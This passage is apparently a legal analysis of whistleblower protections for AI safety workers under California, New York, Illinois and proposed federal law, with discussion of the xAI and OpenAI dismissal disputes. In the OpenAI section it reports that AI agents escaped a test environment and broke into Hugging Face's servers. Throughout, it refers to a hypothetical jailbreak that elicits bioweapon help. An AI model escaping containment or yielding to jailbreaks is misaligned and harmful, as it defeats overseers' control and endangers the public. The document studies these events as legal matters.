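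If the tester works in California for a frontier developer, SB 53 probably protects them. Assessing the risk of a biological attack is their job, and the test results suggest that the model gives the sort of help the law describes. The tester needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the law's threshold, and the company's own test results are good evidence of that, though the company could reply that textbooks contain the same information or that few users would bypass the safeguards. SB 53 also has no trade secret exception like the one in section 1102.5.

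### When breaking a safety promise breaks the law

SB 53 also creates new violations for employees to report. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what they do to reduce them, and how they review both before releasing a model. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, though they may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger the public. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

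Suppose a company's framework promises not to release a model that can help make biological weapons until the model's safeguards pass a certain test. If the company releases the model after the safeguards fail, it has broken state law as well as its own promise. Any of its California employees, not only those who work on safety, can then report the violation to any government agency under section 1102.5. SB 53 expressly preserves this right.

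The company in the test case has broken no law, so if it is large enough to need a framework, that framework allowed the release and the company published the required summary. This is possible because companies write their own frameworks and can make them vague. They can also change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

In comments to a California working group on AI policy (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*), Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned against protecting reports of dangers only when the company has violated its own policies. They thought such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by protecting reports of catastrophic risk separately. But protection for an employee who does not work on safety, or who knows of a smaller danger, may still depend on how much the company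 promised.

### Illinois and New York

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and describes New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception, because its general whistleblower statute protects employees who tell the government or a supervisor about an employer's activity that they believe in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

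Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and many independent contractors, so it could protect an outside tester whom SB 53 excludes. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. They don't have to if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that a supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it.

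The tester would have a good claim in either state, without having to show that 50 people might die or that the threat is on a list. Several AI companies have offices in New York, but someone who works in California cannot normally choose New York law just because it is better. Two colleagues who run the same tests on the same model may therefore have different rights if they work in offices in different states.

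New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which regulate large frontier developers, take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act does not appear to have a whistleblower section. The clearest benefit of both laws for employees is indirect, because they create new safety duties and the two states' general whistleblower statutes already protect people who report violations of state law.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

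Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, on June 9, 2026. The Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that he filed the case in Santa Clara County, California. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 because he had repeatedly warned its leaders about the risks of its chatbot, Grok, including discrimination, misinformation and help with dangerous weapons.

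The Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, reports Kim's account that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safety measures Kim wanted. Kim says Ba fired him just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

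Kim could not use SB 53, which took effect more than three months after his dismissal. Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect him either, because SpaceX did not buy xAI until 2026. He is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law, so he has to connect his safety warnings to a violation of law or a public policy.

His complaint does this by arguing that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the possible violations involve internet regulation, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives. He adds in the complaint that Grok later proved him right by producing hateful remarks and comparing itself to Hitler.

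xAI can respond that section 1102.5 protects information that "discloses a violation", not a prediction that one will happen. The statute's wording gives this argument some support. Its separate protection for people who refuse to take part in an activity covers conduct that "would result in" a violation, while the part on reports has no such language. Kim's best reply may be that some violations had already happened by the time he complained. Hateful output from a chatbot is often legal, though, so he would need to identify the law that each example broke. His public policy claim may be more flexible, since the inspector in *Green* needed only a reasonable suspicion, but he too had specific regulations to point to.

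The timing of the dismissal could help Kim. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer from firing someone because it believes the person may disclose a violation, so he might have a claim even though he never gave the presentation. He would still have to show that he had planned to discuss violations, not just risks.

On October 16, 2026, Kim repeated his allegations at a New York City Council hearing. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that he testified that a boss had called AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway, and that he claimed the company pressured him to bypass safety features. If he refused, and bypassing them would have broken a law, he could also use the protection for people who refuse to take part in a violation. A SpaceX manager told the Council that she did not know about Kim's dismissal, but the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, later told reporters that she did not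 believe the manager. No court appears to have ruled on the case as of early December 2026, and Kim's account remains an allegation.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. At least some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

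The researchers answered with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) summarises both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

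OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publish the evidence, and it is still unclear exactly what each researcher shared.

Even if the researchers' account is accurate, they may have no whistleblower claim based on what they told the outside organisation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said California law protects reports to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would protect disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. But he declined to say whether OpenAI had been right to fire the researchers until more facts were known.

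SB 53 likewise requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not protect an employee who gives information to one of those third parties. A company can therefore bring in an evaluator and still fire an employee for telling the evaluator more than the company wanted. The California Labor Commissioner also lists a law that protects employees who disclose information about their working conditions, but a model's danger to the public is not a working condition.

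There is a good argument for Bullock's view if the information could help someone attack OpenAI's systems, since a private group may be less able than a government office to keep it secure. That argument is much weaker if an employee gave a company's chosen investigator the facts needed to investigate.

The researchers could have a claim if they also reported violations to managers or the government, and those reports contributed to OpenAI's decision to fire them. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information. Neither side has identified such a report in its public account.

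### Proving why a company fired someone

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety weeks earlier. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

If her objections were protected reports, California's 90-day presumption would probably help her link them to her dismissal. But section 1102.5 would require her to show that she had reasonable cause to believe the launch involved, or would involve, a violation of law. Telling managers that a product is risky is not enough. She would also face the same dispute as Kim over violations that had not yet happened.

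OpenAI would then offer the discrimination complaint as its reason. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that an employer could easily rebut the presumption if it caught a worker stealing a day after the worker made a protected report. A disputed discrimination complaint is harder to judge. A court would want to know who made it and when, whether the people who investigated it knew about her safety objections, and whether OpenAI had fired others for similar conduct. Most of that evidence would be in OpenAI's files, and she would probably have to sue to get it.

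## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and later federal proposals

California, New York and Illinois probably protect the tester, but a tester in another state may have no claim. A federal statute could remove that difference. In May 2025, Senator Charles Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate (S. 1792). The House version is H.R. 3460.

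### What the 2025 bill protects

The bill would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer who reports that a company guards its newest model poorly would be protected, even if the poor security is legal.

An AI violation includes any breach of federal law that is related to AI or committed while developing, deploying or using it. It also includes a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

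The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to almost any business that pays them, regardless of its revenue or computing power, so a hospital that uses AI would have the same duties as OpenAI.

Workers could report to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. Within the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to act. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, may not qualify either, because it is not a regulator.

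The bill's procedure closely follows Sarbanes-Oxley, with the same contributing-factor test and right to move to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided within 180 days. But the bill takes its complaint rules from the aviation whistleblower law, which gives workers only 90 days to file, half the time Sarbanes-Oxley allows.

The time limits for going to court are much longer, at six years from the retaliation or three years from when the worker learned the key facts, with a maximum of ten years. The bill does not specify which limit applies if the six years have passed but the three have not. The later one probably applies, because otherwise the ten-year maximum would have no effect. A worker who misses the 90-day deadline would probably never reach court, so these longer limits would not help them.

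Under the bill, a worker who wins gets reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract can waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the bill offers no awards for information. An award for the tester would need a source of money other than penalties, because a lawful release incurs none.

### The test case under the bill

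The tester is an employee and wants to tell an official, so the only question is whether the bill covers the subject of the report. The company broke no federal law. The jailbreak is not a security vulnerability as the bill uses the term, because it lets a user misuse the model but not acquire it. The tester's claim therefore depends on the bill's language about failing to respond appropriately.

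If the company saw the results and released the model unchanged, the tester has a strong claim that the release was the failure. If the company instead added a filter that blocks some questions about pathogens, began monitoring users, and had a committee accept the remaining risk, it would argue that it had responded and that the tester merely disagreed with its decision. The tester would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, but a court would have no regulation that defines an adequate response.

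The wording is also a problem for early warnings. When a tester tells a manager about the results on the day they arrive, the company has not yet had a chance to respond to the danger. Read literally, the bill does not protect that report, although it is the kind companies should most want to receive.

Sayidali and colleagues argue for federal protection by imagining an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment, as one did in July 2026, and warned the government beforehand. Even the 2025 bill might not protect that employee unless OpenAI had already ignored the risk.

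### Amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues published their analysis through two organisations that support the bill: the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people inside AI companies raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Their main proposal is to delete the words about an appropriate response, so that the bill protects any report of a substantial and specific danger, as the law for federal employees does.

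They argue that the wording makes a whistleblower prove both a danger and a failure to respond appropriately, which no comparable law requires. They also point out that the bill does not define an appropriate response, and that an employer could use even a cosmetic measure as a defence. The burden of proof is lighter than they suggest, because the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief on both points. Their concern about the employer's defence is more serious. Often only senior managers know what a company has done about a danger, so a tester might reasonably think it had done nothing and then spend months in court defending that belief.

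The words may be in the bill because it protects reports of "conduct", and a danger is not conduct. Congress could solve this by listing dangers separately, as it did in the laws for federal contractors.

#### State law and outside evaluators

The bill protects only reports of federal violations, but states have passed most of the new AI safety rules. Gitau and colleagues propose extending it to violations of state AI laws and letting workers report them to state regulators and attorneys general. The change would give employees in California better remedies but little new protection, because California already protects reports of state violations. It would do more for contractors, and for people in states with weak whistleblower laws whose employers are breaking California's rules.

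The amendment would also cover outside evaluators by protecting anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Without it, an AI company that works with evaluators through an unpaid partnership is not their "employer" under the bill, because it pays them nothing.

This gap is somewhat narrower than the analysis implies. The bill covers reports of violations by companies other than the employer, so it already forbids an evaluation organisation from firing a researcher for reporting an AI company to a regulator. But it does not protect the researcher from the AI company, which could cut off access or press the organisation to remove them. A court can more easily order a company to reinstate an employee than to keep cooperating with a critic, and some companies might respond to a rule requiring such cooperation by giving fewer outsiders access.

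#### Equity and visas

The bill doubles back pay but does not specify whether back pay includes equity. According to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts disagree about how to treat unvested shares, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. The amendment would expressly include equity in the back pay to be doubled.

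Kokotajlo's case shows how much an employee can have at stake, so clearer wording would help. But the analysis overstates the problem in suggesting that a worker might recover only 20 to 30 percent of the loss. By its own figures, doubling cash salary would return roughly 86 to 112 percent of a year's total pay. The amendment matters most when shares have risen steeply since the company granted them. Doubling their value could then also produce a very large award, and the proposed wording does not say which date a court should use to value the shares.

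Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses their job usually has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave, while the bill makes a worker wait 180 days before going to court. Gitau and colleagues would treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and give workers who make a credible case permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. The reasoning is sound, because back pay is a poor remedy for someone who has already had to leave the country. But the change may meet strong political opposition, because it would turn an employment bill partly into an immigration bill.

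#### Deterring retaliation

Two of the proposals borrow from existing laws. One would adopt California's 90-day presumption of retaliation, and the other would forbid agreements that discourage reporting, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations. The second is more valuable because the bill's ban on waivers helps only people who know their NDA is unenforceable.

The proposed penalties are harder to defend. A company could owe up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue for each violation, so a company with $100 billion in revenue could owe as much as $1 billion for one dismissal. A manager who knowingly retaliated against someone for reporting a substantial and specific danger could face five years in prison. That prison term is severe when courts have hardly begun to decide which AI risks count as substantial and specific dangers.

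#### Going public

Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosures to the public if official channels had failed, if the worker reasonably believed that using them would be futile or lead to retaliation, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Federal employees already have some protection for direct disclosure to the public, although Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in US law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights.

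Still, this is the riskiest of the amendments. It excludes classified information but not instructions for misusing a model. A tester who believed officials would do nothing could publish a jailbreak and claim protection, even though publication would make an attack more likely.

### The case against protecting reports of lawful dangers

The public record on the bill is one-sided. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that signed a letter in favour. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of those groups, argued in a release from Senator Coons's office (2025) that employees have first-hand knowledge of practices that could endanger the public. No major AI company or trade group appears to have published detailed objections to the bill. Serious objections do exist, however, and LawAI raised some of them while arguing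 for stronger protection.

One objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is vague. An AI company makes many disputed judgements about risk, and its managers may not know which complaints the law protects. An employee who expects to be fired could first write a memo about a danger, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The problem is worse because the bill covers every employer that uses AI, not just the few that train the most capable models.

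The reasonable-belief test partly answers this objection. An employee who wrote only that AI might someday end the world would fail it, while one who reported test results showing that a released model helps with biological weapons would probably pass. But a court applies the test after the company has begun paying lawyers, so weak claims would still cost the company money. Employers already bear similar costs under the laws that protect railway and car workers who report dangers.

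LawAI also worried that a company might hire a rival's employee to obtain the rival's secrets. The 2025 bill would not protect such an employee, because a competitor is not a permitted recipient, and NDAs would remain enforceable against anyone who shared secrets with a competitor. The concern therefore applies mainly to broader proposals.

The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. The bill lets a worker report to any of the 535 members of Congress, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. The bill also sets no rules for how recipients must store or share what they learn. A jailbreaking method could leak from a congressional office even if the worker reported it in confidence.

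Trade secret law creates a related problem for the tester. The bill protects only a "lawful act", and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If the jailbreaking method is a trade secret, the company could argue that disclosing it was unlawful and that the bill therefore does not protect the tester. The tester would be safer reporting the test results without the method.

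On balance, these objections support narrow reporting channels and careful handling of dangerous details. They are a much weaker reason to deny protection to someone who confidentially tells the right official about a danger that no law yet forbids.

### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It is a discussion draft, published for comment before being introduced as a bill. Section 113 copies most of the 2025 bill almost word for word, including its provisions on covered workers, recipients of reports, complaint procedure, time limits, double back pay and the ban on waivers. Neither text offers awards. They differ mainly in what a worker may report.

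| Subject of the report | 2025 bill | Section 113 of the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Security lapses that could let others acquire advanced AI | Protected | Omitted |
| Violations of federal law | Protected if related to AI, or committed while developing, deploying or using it | Protected if related to AI |
| Dangers that break no law | Protected if the response was not appropriate | Omitted from "AI violation", but possibly protected through a cross-reference |
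| Common products with AI inside, such as word processors | Excluded from the definition of an "artificial system" | No exclusion |

The outcome of the test case depends on the cross-reference in Section 113, which also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If courts applied it to private workers, the tester would be better off than under the 2025 bill, because the paragraph does not mention an appropriate response. The other protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. Gitau and colleagues want to add this protection to the 2025 bill.

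A company would reply that those paragraphs protect only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so a private-sector tester cannot make a disclosure "under" them. The tester could answer that the words would then have almost no effect in a section about businesses. But because the clause does not mention AI, the tester's reading would let workers at nearly every American business report gross mismanagement or any public danger, as federal employees can. The tester might win, but courts are reluctant to believe that Congress made so large a change through a cross-reference.

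The draft would also create new federal duties, which would give employees new violations to report. Like SB 53, it would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. It would also require them to hire licensed auditors twice a year. For example, an engineer who told the Attorney General that the company was withholding records from its auditors would be reporting a federal violation.

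Section 113's list of recipients does not include the auditors. The draft requires companies to give auditors access to staff, but an engineer who volunteered a worrying result to an auditor could be in much the same position as the researchers OpenAI fired in the dispute over METR.

### What pre-emption would do to state protections

Section 121 of the draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. This federal pre-emption of state law would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, state common-law remedies, and laws that apply to a model after it is deployed.

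The general whistleblower statutes of California, New York and Illinois and lawsuits over dismissals that violate public policy would therefore survive. The tester would still have a good claim in New York or Illinois.

The whistleblower provisions of SB 53 are less certain to survive preemption because they apply only to frontier developers. An employee could argue that they regulate how companies treat workers, not how they develop models, but the draft's sponsors may disagree. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office that describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft, and adds that whistleblower standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level".

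Under the draft, SB 53's protection might depend on when an employee reports. The draft defines development to include the decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. A company could therefore argue that SB 53 no longer protected an employee who gave a warning at that stage. The tester in the test case, who reports after the release, could rely on the exemption for deployed models. That difference would give employees a reason to wait until the public was already exposed to the danger.

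Pre-emption would also indirectly weaken the general statutes. If SB 53's rules on pre-release testing lost their force, an employee who reported a breach of them would no longer be reporting a violation of an enforceable law.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft does not clearly do that for whistleblowers. A California tester could lose explicit protection for reporting catastrophic risk and get in its place a cross-reference that may not apply to them. But the draft would help employees in states that now protect few reports, and would give contractors rights they lack under SB 53. Section 113 has no expiry date, so those gains would outlast the three years of pre-emption.

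### Where the proposals stand

The 2025 bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. A year later, the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor showed no further action.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons then tried to attach the 2025 bill's protections to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, SA 6115, among more than 200 that senators filed on June 24. It "was ordered to lie on the table", which here means that senators could take it up later, not that they had rejected it. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those of the 2025 bill. They credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covers them.

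In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the version passed by the House with one from a Senate committee. As of early December, there appears to be no public final text that includes the whistleblower amendment.

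Senators were also negotiating a broader AI law. On September 14, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that senators were debating whether to make companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the override covered SB 53 and the federal law had no whistleblower protection of its own, the tester in California could lose their best claim with no federal claim to replace it.

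The talks do not appear to have produced a bill by early December. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has announced her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. The Great American AI Act still appears to be a discussion draft.

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress and start again in committee. The defence bill is probably the last realistic chance to enact their protections before this Congress ends.
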